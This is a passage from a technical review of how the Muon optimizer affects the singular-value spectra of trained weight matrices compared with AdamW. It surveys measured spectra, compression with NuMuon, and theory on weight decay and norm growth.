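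Two other papers support the repulsion itself. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) derived it earlier and concluded that the final spectrum depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio. *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024) describes the spectrum evolving from the Marchenko-Pastur law to the distribution of a "Coulomb gas", a set of mutually repelling particles held together by an external force. It confirmed this fully in a simple generative model, a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, and found empirical support in a small GPT.

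### Noise under Muon

This equation doesn't seem to have a finished version for Muon. *From Muon to Spectra*, a blog draft, replaces SGD's gradient term with an equal drift for every singular value, but it assumes that each update is perfectly aligned with the weights and always shrinks them. It also doesn't solve for the final distribution, and its table of experimental results is blank, so its prediction that Muon gives thinner tails than SGD is a conjecture.

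Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, answers a narrower question: what does the average orthogonalized step look like when noise is much larger than the true gradient? For a single number, orthogonalizing means taking the sign. If the true gradient is $y$ and the noise has standard deviation $\tau$, much larger than $y$, then the sign is positive only slightly more often than negative when $y$ is positive. Its average is about $0.8\,y/\tau$, which is proportional to $y$. Xie proves the same for matrices. For a large $N \times N$ matrix with true gradient $Y$ and independent Gaussian noise in each entry, the average orthogonalized gradient is about

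$$\frac{0.85}{\tau\sqrt{N}}\;Y.$$

When the noise is much larger than a gradient with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon changes the singular values of weights aligned with that gradient in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1 on average, as SGD does. Each update still has equal singular values, but most of its directions come from noise and cancel over many updates.

Even when the learning rates are set so that Muon and SGD take the same average step, Muon's steps vary more. For a large square matrix, a single orthogonalized step has about 39% more variance than an SGD step. With momentum of 0.95, the excess variance accumulated over many steps falls to 8% for a 64 × 64 matrix.

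Xie also measured noise in the momentum of a small character-level transformer, using the ratio of the average gradient's Frobenius norm to the typical norm of the noise. The ratio fell from 8 to 11 at step 100 to between 1.0 and 1.7 at step 400, so equal growth should describe early training better than late training. Even when the ratio is above 1, weak components can lie below the noise, because a few strong ones may supply most of the norm. These measurements used an effective batch size of 64, and larger batches would reduce the noise.

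### Where the simple picture breaks down

Most of an update changes the singular vectors of the weights and, to first order, leaves the singular values unchanged. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (Goyal and Ramkumar, 2026) measured this part as a fraction of each update and found it very close to 1. A high fraction is expected even for a random update, because an $n \times n$ matrix has $n^2$ entries but only $n$ singular values. For a random update to a 768 × 768 matrix, the expected fraction of the squared norm that leaves the singular values unchanged is 767/768.

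The change in $\sigma_k$ under Muon is $-\eta\,u_k^\top O v_k$, where $O$ is the orthogonalized momentum. This equals $\pm\eta$ only if the weights and the momentum share their singular vectors. If $O$ has a random orientation relative to 768 × 768 weights, singular values typically change by $\eta/\sqrt{768}$, or about $0.036\eta$, with some growing and others shrinking.

The deep linear theory avoids this problem by assuming alignment from the start. This assumption is well justified for gradient descent, because the strongest component grows much faster than the rest and small random weights soon line up with it. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't line up this way in linear attention under spectral descent, where all directions grow equally fast. In their simulations without the assumption, all heads still learned at the same time. Vasudeva and colleagues likewise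 found that different components grew at similar rates with random initial weights, limited data and Muon's momentum, but in a linear model.

Muon orthogonalizes a running sum of gradients, which can point in the wrong direction for a while. Suppose the gradient along one component has long been constant and reverses when the component passes its target. With $\mu = 0.95$, the momentum takes about 13 steps to change sign. SGD's steps along that component shrink steadily during this time, while Muon's stay almost full-sized until the momentum is nearly zero.

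## Measured weight spectra of Muon-trained and Adam-trained networks

The theory does not determine the final spectrum, so several groups have measured trained weights directly. In most networks, Muon produces a flatter spectrum than Adam or AdamW, but in large language models the Muon spectrum is still far from flat.

### Transformer language models

Liu and colleagues made the largest comparison. They trained a second version of Moonlight with AdamW and otherwise the same settings. Both versions are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small matrix called the router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Over the first 1.2 trillion training tokens, they tracked the normalized SVD entropy of six groups of matrices: query and output, key and value, experts, shared experts, routers, and the ordinary feed-forward matrices of the first layer. The entropy was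 higher under Muon in every group at every checkpoint, and the gap was largest in the routers. At 1.2 trillion tokens, it was higher under Muon in over 90% of the individual matrices.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds on their 160-million-parameter models, trained on the FineWeb collection of web text. They measured normalized SVD entropy, effective rank from squared values, the energy in the top ten directions, and the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile of the squared singular values. This ratio ignores outliers, so it describes the bulk of the spectrum. By these measures, the query and key matrices had flatter spectra under Muon, and so did the value, attention-output and feed-forward output matrices, with or without gating. Muon's results hardly varied between seeds, while Adam's varied a lot and fluctuated during training. The size of the gap in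 a single-seed study may therefore depend on the particular Adam run.

In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) trained a 12-layer NanoGPT model with 124 million parameters for 5,000 steps on OpenWebText, a web-text dataset. The entropy of the plain singular values was higher under Muon in the query, key, value and attention-output matrices at every checkpoint. The gap averaged about 0.38 nats, which corresponds to an effective rank 1.46 times as high.

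For the attention input projection, the paper reports an "effective rank" (by its formula, the nuclear rank) of 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW, and nuclear norms of 655.7 and 386.0. These figures imply Frobenius norms of about 86 and 82, so the weights were about equally large overall, and the main difference was that the singular values were more even under Muon. An AI system wrote the whole paper except for one section, in which the human authors say they inspected the theorems, experimental logs and numerical summaries.

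In all three studies, the Muon-trained model also performed better, so the difference in spectra could be a side effect of its lower loss. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, avoided this problem by tuning two 561-million-parameter NanoChat models to reach similar scores on CORE, an average over many benchmarks. Each model was trained on about 11 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The query, key, value and feed-forward matrices all had higher stable rank and SVD entropy under Muon. This is the best evidence that lower loss doesn't fully explain the difference in spectra.

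### Mamba and networks for 3D shapes

Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Meets Mamba*, studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Each of its 24 layers has two large matrices, an input projection and an output projection. They trained 130-million-parameter models on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, using Muon for neither projection, one of them, or both, and AdamW for everything else. They report the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) and the effective rank, computed from plain singular values.

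The table below gives averages over layers for one seed. In the Muon rows, Muon trained only the projection being measured. The random rows give the values predicted by the Marchenko-Pastur law for Gaussian matrices of the same shape.

| Projection | Weights | Condition number | Effective rank (of 768) | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | AdamW | 20.56 | 647 | 23.3 |
| Input | Muon | 4.73 | 733 | 5.5 |
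| Input | Random | 2.8 | 744 | |
| Output | AdamW | 20.18 | 656 | 11.6 |
| Output | Muon | 8.95 | 698 | 4.4 |
| Output | Random | 5.8 | 711 | |

The singular value spectra of these Muon-trained matrices are nearly flat, but the matrices are also close to random. Some of the flatness may be left over from initialization, and training with Muon may add fewer directions with large singular values than training with AdamW does.

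The effect was mostly confined to the matrices that Muon trained. With Muon on the input projection only, the condition number of the output projection was 19.33, almost the same as with AdamW throughout. But with Muon on the output projection only, the condition number of the AdamW-trained input projection fell to 15.47 and its effective rank rose to 692, about half the increase seen when Muon trained that matrix itself. So a layer's spectrum can depend somewhat on the optimizer used for other layers.

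Muon flattened the input projection's spectrum more than the output projection's, but training the input projection with Muon lowered validation loss by only 0.031, compared with 0.116 for the output projection. The input projection is a stack of five smaller matrices with different functions. Under AdamW, two of them had condition numbers of about 25 to 40 and the other three about 6 to 9. Muon reduced the condition numbers of the first two to about 9 to 15 and had little effect on the other three, whose spectra were already fairly even under AdamW.

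Stupariu and Manolache studied three networks that classify 3D shapes from the ModelNet40 dataset. Unlike PointNet and DGCNN, EGNN is rotation-equivariant, meaning that when the input shape rotates, the network's internal description of it rotates in the same way. The weights had higher stable rank and effective rank under Muon in most layers of all three networks, and in every layer of EGNN. The activations also had higher ranks under Muon, and their effective rank in EGNN's final layer was about twice as high.

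### A vision transformer that kept its rank under AdamW

Beneventano and colleagues also report a case in which AdamW did not concentrate the spectrum. They trained a small NanoGPT on Shakespeare and a small vision transformer, which processes image patches like tokens, on CIFAR-10. They made three runs for each optimizer and dataset. On Shakespeare, stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon reached a lower validation loss. On CIFAR-10, stable rank did not collapse under either optimizer, and AdamW performed better.

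AdamW therefore doesn't always cause the collapse, and a high stable rank doesn't guarantee better performance. The experiment can't show what made the difference, because the two tasks differ in more than the type of data, and the researchers call it only "directional evidence". The result also doesn't hold for all vision tasks, since the networks for 3D shapes had lower ranks under Adam and performed better with Muon.

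### Which comparisons were matched

Learning rate, weight decay and training length can all affect a spectrum, so differences between optimizers are easiest to interpret when both are well tuned and produce about equally good models, conditions that no study fully met.

| Comparison | Settings | Performance of Muon against Adam or AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Same for both | Better on 10 of 11 benchmarks |
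| Wang and colleagues | Same number of steps, ten seeds | Loss 3.57 against 3.92 without gating |
| Beneventano and colleagues, OpenWebText | Same learning rate and weight decay, one seed | Lower loss |
| Qu and colleagues | Tuned for similar benchmark scores | Similar |
| Battalov and colleagues | Learning rate tuned for each; weight decay only for AdamW | Loss 3.30 to 3.39 against 3.42 |
| Stupariu and Manolache | Learning rate and weight decay tuned for each | Accuracy 2 to 5 points higher |
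| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Different learning-rate schedules | Perplexity 15.4 against 18.8 in the largest model |

Beneventano and colleagues used the same learning rate for both optimizers, which does not ensure that both were tuned equally well, because the same rate can produce updates of very different sizes. In the Mamba study, Muon was run without weight decay, which could account for part of the difference.

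The mismatch in loss probably matters less there. With Muon on the output projection, the model reached AdamW's final loss after about 580 million of the one billion tokens. The spectra already looked the same halfway through training as at the end, so comparing the models at equal loss would have given nearly the same condition numbers as comparing them at the end.

### Low stable rank in Muon-trained models

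A spectrum can be flatter than AdamW's and still be very uneven. Beneventano and colleagues measured a nuclear rank of 58.0 under Muon, about 8% of the maximum of 768, whereas an untrained matrix of that width would have a nuclear rank of at least 550.

Dolatabadi and colleagues found the same pattern with stable rank. They trained a 28-layer model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture on 16.8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, about 1.4 times the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size. Under AdamW, the stable rank of the feed-forward matrices dropped sharply at the start and then stabilized. Under Muon, it stayed high for the first few hundred steps and then gradually settled somewhat above AdamW's level but far below the maximum. The other matrices behaved similarly.

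The researchers then checked the published weights of Moonlight and Kimi K2 and found that the stable rank in both models was a small fraction of its maximum. Moonlight therefore supports both findings, since its weights have higher SVD entropy than those of its AdamW-trained counterpart but still have a low stable rank.

However, the stable rank of even a random square matrix is only a quarter of the maximum, and a single outlier can pull it far lower. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 20 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 11, or 0.3% of the maximum, but a normalized SVD entropy of 0.95. All but one of its singular values are equal, so discarding most of them would introduce a large error. A low stable rank therefore shows that the top direction is strong, but not that a few directions are enough to reproduce the matrix.

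Small adapter matrices can have much flatter spectra. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with LoRA, which freezes each pretrained matrix and trains a correction $BA$ to it. In their runs, $B$ had 8 columns and $A$ had 8 rows, so neither could have a stable rank above 8. Stable ranks were about 6 to 7 under Muon and 3 to 5 under Adam. The values for $B$ are better evidence of the optimizer's effect, because $B$ starts at zero and its spectrum comes entirely from training. $A$ starts out random, and an untrained 8 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix already has a stable rank of about 7.3, so a high value for $A$ need not come from training.

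### NuMuon and compression

Compression is a more direct test of how many directions a matrix needs. Low-rank methods replace an $m \times n$ matrix with the product of an $m \times k$ and a $k \times n$ matrix, which requires storing $k(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. Shrinking a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by 40% this way leaves only about 1,229 of its 4,096 singular directions.

Dolatabadi and colleagues found that Muon-trained models tolerated moderate compression but deteriorated quickly beyond that. They designed a variant of Muon, NuMuon, to make the weights easier to compress. Muon's step is the best one under a limit on the update's spectral norm. NuMuon adds a limit on its nuclear norm:

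$$\min_{\Delta}\,\langle M, \Delta\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta\|_2 \le \rho,\quad \|\Delta\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} \le \tau.$$

As with Muon, the best $\Delta$ has the same singular vectors as the momentum $M = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, so only its singular values $s_i$ remain to be chosen. They should make $\sum_i \sigma_i s_i$ as large as possible, but each can be at most $\rho$ and their sum at most $\tau$. The best way to spend this budget is to give the full $\rho$ to the strongest momentum direction, then to the next, and so on until it runs out. If $\tau = k\rho$, the result is

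$$\Delta = -\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i v_i^\top.$$

NuMuon moves the weights equally far along the top $k$ singular directions of the momentum and not at all along the rest. In the main experiments, $k$ fell from full rank to a quarter of full rank during training. NuMuon computes the top singular vectors with an approximate SVD, which made each step about 18% slower than Muon's in the largest model.

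NuMuon gave a lower stable rank than Muon in every matrix of every layer, in all three architectures tested (0.6 to 1.8 billion parameters). The researchers then compressed the models with three methods, ASVD, SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD. The table shows the perplexity of the 1.8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

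| | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 18.75 | 15.39 | 17.56 |
| ASVD, 40% compression | 718.71 | 1,443.55 | 20.56 |
| SVD-LLM, 40% compression | 27.94 | 26.39 | 19.18 |
| Dobi-SVD, 40% compression | 28.83 | 20.44 | 18.63 |

Whether the Muon-trained or the AdamW-trained model compressed better depended on the method. SVD-LLM raised perplexity by 71% for the Muon-trained model and 49% for the AdamW-trained one, while Dobi-SVD raised it by 33% and 54%, respectively. ASVD ruined both models. The NuMuon-trained model's perplexity rose by only 6% to 17%. The compression methods also use information about activations or further training, so these results don't depend on the weight spectrum alone.

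Dolatabadi and colleagues describe NuMuon's performance before compression as comparable to Muon's, but in their results NuMuon lost about two-thirds of Muon's perplexity improvement over AdamW. The trade-off between performance before and after compression is clearer in their tests on Qwen3-0.6B, where they used Dobi-SVD to compress the models by 80%. Compression raised Muon's perplexity from 19.20 to 50.31. When NuMuon used only 5% of the directions throughout training, compression raised perplexity only from 29.13 to 31.93, but the starting value was much higher than Muon's. A schedule that started with high-rank updates and later switched to 25% of the directions gave 20.01 before compression and 33.39 after it.

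## Why orthogonalized updates do not give flat weight spectra

Muon built Moonlight and Kimi K2 from nearly flat updates, yet Dolatabadi and colleagues found low stable ranks in the weights of both. Without weight decay, the trained weights equal the initial weights minus the sum of all updates,

$$W_T = W_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t O_t,$$

and a sum of flat matrices need not be flat:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

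Both matrices on the left have singular values (1, 1), but their sum has singular values (2, 0) because they add along the first axis and cancel along the second.

### Recurring and changing directions

For fixed unit vectors $u$ and $v$, each orthogonalized update $O_t$ adds its alignment $u^\top O_t v$, a number between −1 and 1, to the total along this pair. If the alignment is always $a$, the total after $T$ steps is $aT$. If it has the same size but a random sign at each step, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about $a\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 steps, the total from the constant alignment is about 100 times larger.

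*MuonGS* (2026) gives an example where every direction recurs. With the loss $\exp(\operatorname{tr} W)$ and initial weights $-bI$, the gradient is always a positive multiple of the identity matrix $I$, so each orthogonalized update is exactly $I$. After $t$ steps the weights are $-(b+\eta t)I$, so their singular values grow linearly and remain equal.

At the other extreme, the updates could be independent random orthogonal matrices, which favor no direction, and their sum would still not have a flat spectrum. The sum of two such large $n \times n$ matrices has singular values spread between 0 and 2, and its stable rank is only $n/2$. As the number of updates increases, the sum approaches a Gaussian random matrix, with a stable rank of $n/4$.

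### An illustration with 10,000 steps

The following calculation is an illustration and does not model real training. It assumes 10,000 exactly orthogonal updates to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that starts at zero, with a learning rate of 1 and no weight decay. In the first case, the updates are independent and random. The second case differs only in that the updates have an average alignment of 0.05 with one fixed pair of directions.

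Each random update has a squared Frobenius norm of 1,000, and independent updates are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of $T = 10^4$ updates has a squared Frobenius norm of about $10^7$. The largest singular value of the sum is about $2\sqrt{T} = 200$, which gives a stable rank of about $10^7/200^2 = 250$.

The recurring pair adds a component of size $0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 500$. Random matrix theory says that a component of size $\theta$ added to this noise produces a singular value of about

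$$\theta + \frac{T}{\theta} = 500 + \frac{10{,}000}{500} = 520.$$

| | Random updates only | With one recurring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 200 | 520 |
| Frobenius norm | 3,162 | 3,202 |
| Stable rank | 250 | 38 |
| Nuclear rank | 720 | 710 |

One direction reduces the stable rank by a factor of more than six but hardly affects the nuclear rank, so Muon-trained weights can have both a low stable rank and high SVD entropy.

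An average alignment of 0.05 is hard to notice in a single update, because a random 1,000 × 1,000 orthogonal matrix typically has an alignment of about 0.03 in magnitude with any given pair. The recurring component rises above the noise once $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{T}$, which takes only 400 steps here.

A single weak direction can't explain the nuclear rank of only 58 that Beneventano and colleagues measured in one Muon-trained matrix. A rank that low would require many recurring directions of unequal strength. Gradient noise is one possible source of the unequal strengths. When noise dominates, Muon's average update is proportional to the true gradient, as Xie proved, so directions with a stronger gradient also have a higher average alignment.

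There is some evidence that real updates line up with the existing weights. Goyal and Ramkumar found that, for every optimizer they tested on a small language model, a larger share of the updates changed the weights' singular values than would be expected from random updates. This share was concentrated in the weights' leading directions under AdamW but spread almost evenly over all directions under Muon, so Muon reinforces the top directions less than AdamW does. The measurements cover only 1,530 steps and don't show the sign of these changes, so they can't separate directions that grow steadily from directions that go back and forth.

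### Other reasons why the sum isn't flat

The initial weights usually have the uneven spectrum of a Gaussian matrix. They can also hide recurring directions, because a component stands out only if its singular value is more than half the random part's largest singular value. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose initial entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.63. Some matrices start at zero, including the output matrices in Goyal and Ramkumar's language model. With exact orthogonalization and a full-rank gradient, such a matrix has equal singular values after the first step but generally not after the second.

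The updates aren't perfectly flat either. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the stable rank of updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.59 and 0.64 of the maximum in two Muon runs, compared with 0.015 under AdamW. Singular values spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.2, the usual range after five Newton-Schulz iterations, would give 0.64. This scatter probably matters little when it varies from step to step, but the iterations leave very weak directions too small every time, which consistently favors the stronger ones.

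Momentum makes successive updates overlap, so their random contributions cancel more slowly. If this overlap decays at the same rate as the momentum, with $\mu = 0.95$, the random part of the summed updates is about $\sqrt{39} \approx 6$ times larger than without momentum. Averaging the gradients also makes a weak, persistent signal about 6 times stronger relative to the noise. This raises the updates' average alignment with the signal by a similar factor, as long as the alignment stays small. To a first approximation, momentum therefore makes the sum larger without changing the shape of its spectrum.

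Learning-rate decay gives early updates more weight than late ones. In the illustration, a linear decay to zero gives the spectrum the same shape as stopping a constant-rate run after 7,500 steps, with a stable rank of about 49 instead of 38. In Goyal and Ramkumar's language-model experiment, the share of each update that changed the singular values fell during training under every optimizer, and it fell fastest while the learning rate was decreasing.

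Finally, updates along a direction begin to cancel once its singular value overshoots its target. Over 10,000 equal steps, the singular value could increase 5,250 times and decrease 4,750 times, ending up only 500 steps from where it started. Muon makes step sizes similar across directions, but the data largely determine where each singular value settles.

### Weight decay as a ceiling on singular values

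With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each step becomes $W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)W_t - \eta O_t$. If the update's spectral norm is at most $b$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|W_{t+1}\|_2 - \frac{b}{\lambda} \le (1-\eta\lambda)\left(\|W_t\|_2 - \frac{b}{\lambda}\right).$$

Weights that start below the ceiling $b/\lambda$ stay below it, and any excess shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. For exact orthogonalization without rescaling, $b = 1$ and the ceiling is $1/\lambda$.

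*Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* points out that the argument works for any norm and any bounded update, so an optimizer that uses the signs of the entries limits the largest entry instead of the spectral norm. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with $\lambda = 0.1$, the update scaling of Liu and colleagues gives Muon a ceiling of about 128 on the spectral norm. Sign updates limit each entry to 10, but a matrix whose entries are all 10 has a spectral norm of 40,960. AdamW's updates are only roughly bounded in this way, but its ceiling on a single dominant direction is clearly much looser than Muon's.

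Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show what Muon is minimizing under this ceiling. They treat it as a member of Lion-$\mathcal{K}$, a family of optimizers that generalizes an earlier one called Lion. Each member applies the gradient of a convex function $\mathcal{K}$ to the momentum, then adds weight decay. For Muon, $\mathcal{K}$ is the nuclear norm, and the resulting problem is

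$$\min_W \mathcal{L}(W) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Muon has been proven to converge to points that satisfy the standard optimality conditions for this problem. The same proof shows that, at these points, directions in which the loss still has a gradient have singular values of exactly $1/\lambda$, while directions in which the gradient has vanished can have any singular value from 0 to $1/\lambda$. The ceiling therefore flattens the whole spectrum only if every direction reaches it.

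For example, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* uses the loss $\frac12\|W-A\|_F^2$ as a test case, where $A$ has singular values (30, 12, 5, 1). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best allowed weights have singular values (10, 10, 5, 1), so weight decay makes the largest singular values equal and doesn't change the others.

Trained weights can be far below the ceiling. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* trained a mixture-of-experts model of width 1,024 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the update scaling of Liu and colleagues. A matrix of any shape with every singular value at the ceiling would have an RMS entry of $0.2/\lambda = 2$. The average RMS entry at the end of training was about 0.029, or 1.5% of that value. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with this RMS can't have even one singular value at the ceiling, because that singular value would exceed the matrix's Frobenius norm. The convergence theorem describes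 the limit of very long training with a suitably decreasing learning rate, and this model was far from the fully flat case that the theorem allows.

Weight decay also affects the spectrum below the ceiling. Each decay step scales all singular values by the same factor, but over many steps decay shrinks the contribution of old updates. In the illustration, with a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the recurring part levels off at $0.05/\lambda = 0.5$, and the largest singular value of the random part levels off at $\sqrt{2\eta/\lambda} \approx 0.14$. The stable rank settles at about 20. Without decay, it would keep falling, reaching about 5 after 100,000 steps, because the recurring part would continue to outgrow the random part.

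The learning rate affects the size of the random part but not the level of the recurring part. With constant weight decay, lowering the learning rate should therefore make the spectrum more concentrated, provided training continues long enough for the weights to adjust. Momentum complicates such estimates. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) used a random-walk model of updates and decay and found that the effect of weight decay depends on momentum when the optimizer normalizes its updates.

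### Growth of the spectral norm without decay

Without weight decay, nothing bounds the spectral norm, and it tends to drift upward during training. *Musec* (2026) reports an extreme case from training a medium-sized NanoGPT model at a learning rate of 0.2. Under Muon, the spectral norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices oscillated strongly and reached 300 to 400. MuonClip reduced the growth only in the query and key matrices, while two methods that limit the singular values of the updates kept all the norms below 10.

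Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, looked for the source of the drift. (Lion is a surname here, not the optimizer.) They write the weights as $W = \operatorname{Diag}(g)\,D$, where $g$ lists the lengths of the rows of $W$ and every row of $D$ has length 1. If $g_{\max}$ is the length of the longest row and $P = \operatorname{Diag}(g/g_{\max})$, then

$$\|W\|_2^2 = g_{\max}^2\;\lambda_{\max}\!\left(P\,DD^\top P\right),$$

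where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The first factor measures the size of the rows. The second measures their coherence, meaning how much they point in similar directions, and it equals 1 if the rows are perpendicular to one another.

In a 500-million-parameter model trained with Muon, the spectral norm and the length of the longest row grew together. The coherence factor rose briefly at the start and then stayed bounded. Freezing the row lengths at their initial values eliminated the steady growth of the spectral norm.

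Freezing the row lengths also fixes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The spectral norm could then have grown only if the spectrum had become more concentrated, but it did not grow systematically. In this model, the drift therefore seems to come mainly from growth of the whole matrix rather than from a few directions growing faster than the rest.

Their optimizer, Muown, updates the lengths of the rows with Adam and their directions with Muon. At 500 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.002, it reached a perplexity of 14.14 without weight decay, compared with 14.37 for Muon with decay and 14.40 for Muon without it. In the larger models, Muon's best perplexity was slightly lower without decay than with it (12.20 against 12.27 at 1 billion parameters, and 9.82 against 9.96 at 2.7 billion). Spectral-norm drift is therefore not always harmful, at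 least in runs of up to 53 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues, who trained for longer, found a benefit from decay.

Other measurements also show weights growing steadily outward. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied weight decay to a 162-million-parameter model for only the first 320 updates. Afterwards, the weight norms stayed below those of a run without decay by a roughly constant multiple of the update norm. In a pure random walk, the gap would have gradually closed.

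*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* measured the angle between the weights and the updates and found that the updates point slightly outward. In matrices that feed directly into a normalization layer, the current gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because rescaling such a matrix doesn't change the loss. The outward push comes from the older gradients in the momentum. The weights have already moved along those gradients, so moving along them again increases their norm.

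In the run whose weight decay weakened along with the learning rate, this outward push added about 33 times as much to the squared norm as independent steps would have. The overlap between successive updates with $\mu = 0.95$ could produce a factor of up to about 38 on its own, so the growth of the norm doesn't show that the same directions recur over thousands of steps.

### When equal changes flatten a spectrum

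Even when Muon changes all singular values by the same amount, the spectrum can become flatter if they are growing or more concentrated if they are shrinking.

| Change to (3, 1, 1) | Result | Ratio of largest to smallest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.22 |
| All grow by 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 2.33 | 1.37 |
| All shrink by 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1.08 |
| Only the largest shrinks by 0.5 | (2.5, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 1.32 |

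Beneventano and colleagues derived an exact criterion for the shrinking case. They study a regression problem $XW = Y$ with fewer equations than unknowns, so that many matrices $W$ fit the data perfectly. Starting from one of these solutions, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, they subtract a small multiple of $UV^\top$ and project the result back onto the set of solutions. In continuous time, this gives

$$\dot W = -\eta P_\perp UV^\top, \qquad \dot\sigma_i = -\eta\alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \|P_\perp u_i\|^2,$$

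where $P_\perp$ projects onto the directions that $X$ maps to zero. Each $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the singular vector $u_i$ is invisible to the data. No singular value grows, and those whose directions the data constrain least shrink fastest.

To follow the shape of the spectrum separately from its size, they define $\tilde\sigma_i = \sigma_i/\|W\|_F$ and

$$\tilde R = -\sum_{i\ne j}\log(\tilde\sigma_i+\tilde\sigma_j),$$

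which is lowest when all $r$ nonzero singular values are equal. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d\tilde R}{dt} = \frac{2\eta}{\|W\|_F}\sum_i \alpha_i q_i, \qquad q_i = \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{\tilde\sigma_i+\tilde\sigma_j} - \frac{r(r-1)}{2}\,\tilde\sigma_i.$$

By this measure, the spectrum flattens when $\sum_i \alpha_i q_i$ is negative and concentrates when it is positive. For an uneven spectrum, $q_i$ is negative for the largest singular values and positive for the smallest, so the spectrum flattens only if the large ones shrink enough faster than the small ones. For (3, 1, 1), the $q_i$ are about −1.06, 1.58 and 1.58. If all $\alpha_i$ equal 1, the sum is 2.11 and the spectrum concentrates, as in the table. If the two smaller singular values shrink at the same rate, the largest must shrink more than three times as fast for the spectrum to flatten, because it is three times as large.

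The theorem assumes that the weights always fit the data exactly, that their rank is constant and at least 3, and that all nonzero singular values are different. The example has two equal values, but changing one of them slightly gives nearly the same result. The process also differs from Muon. When the loss is zero the gradient vanishes, so only leftover momentum would move the weights in Muon. The process also uses the singular vectors of $W$ in place of those of the momentum, which Muon uses. A second theorem bounds the error from this substitution, but only for a limited time.

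In small matrix-recovery experiments, the two sets of singular vectors soon became closely aligned. The sum $\sum_i \alpha_i q_i$ was negative on average while the spectrum was flattening, then fluctuated around zero. Beneventano and colleagues call these experiments sanity checks because they used more general measurements than the theorem covers.

The link to language models is even weaker, because the criterion would apply to a layer only if its inputs left some directions unconstrained, and the paper did not measure the rank of those inputs. Its NanoGPT experiments used sequences of 1,024 tokens and a width of 768, so there were more equations than unknowns. The criterion is best seen as proof that Muon can push a spectrum either way, not as a prediction for a particular transformer.

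### Muon does not minimize the nuclear norm

In both the derivation of Muon and the Lion-$\mathcal{K}$ theory, the nuclear norm measures the gradient or momentum, while the constraint on the weights is on their spectral norm. The nuclear norm's role there is therefore no reason to expect Muon to prefer weights with a small nuclear norm, which tend to have low rank.

Beneventano and colleagues also give a geometric argument against this expectation. Among matrices of rank at most $r$ with Frobenius norm $c$, the nuclear norm is largest ($c\sqrt r$) for a flat spectrum of $r$ equal singular values and smallest ($c$) when only one singular value is nonzero. Minimizing the nuclear norm at a fixed Frobenius norm therefore favors the most concentrated spectrum.

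On ten small matrix-recovery problems with many exact solutions, Muon found solutions with nuclear norms 1.29 to 2.02 times the minimum, which was computed with a convex solver. In a larger problem, the ratio was 1.44 and the gap did not close as training continued. The singular values of Muon's solutions also had higher entropy than those of the minimum-norm solutions in all ten small problems, by about 1.08 nats on average, which corresponds to nearly three times the effective rank. Gradient descent with steps of the same norm did not reproduce Muon's behavior, so normalizing the step length can't explain the difference.

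## Rare features and tail associations

The weak singular directions that Muon strengthens might hold knowledge about things that rarely appear in the training data. Wang and colleagues propose this as the main reason Muon beats Adam on language models. They treat some of a transformer's matrices as stores of facts and argue that Muon learns rare facts almost as fast as common ones.

### Facts as outer products

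A linear associative memory is a weight matrix that stores each fact as a pair of vectors. The key $k_i$ might represent "the capital of France" and the value $z_i$ "Paris". The matrix is the sum of their outer products,

$$W = \sum_i z_i k_i^\top.$$

If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, then $Wk_i = z_i$, so each key retrieves its own value without interference from the other facts.

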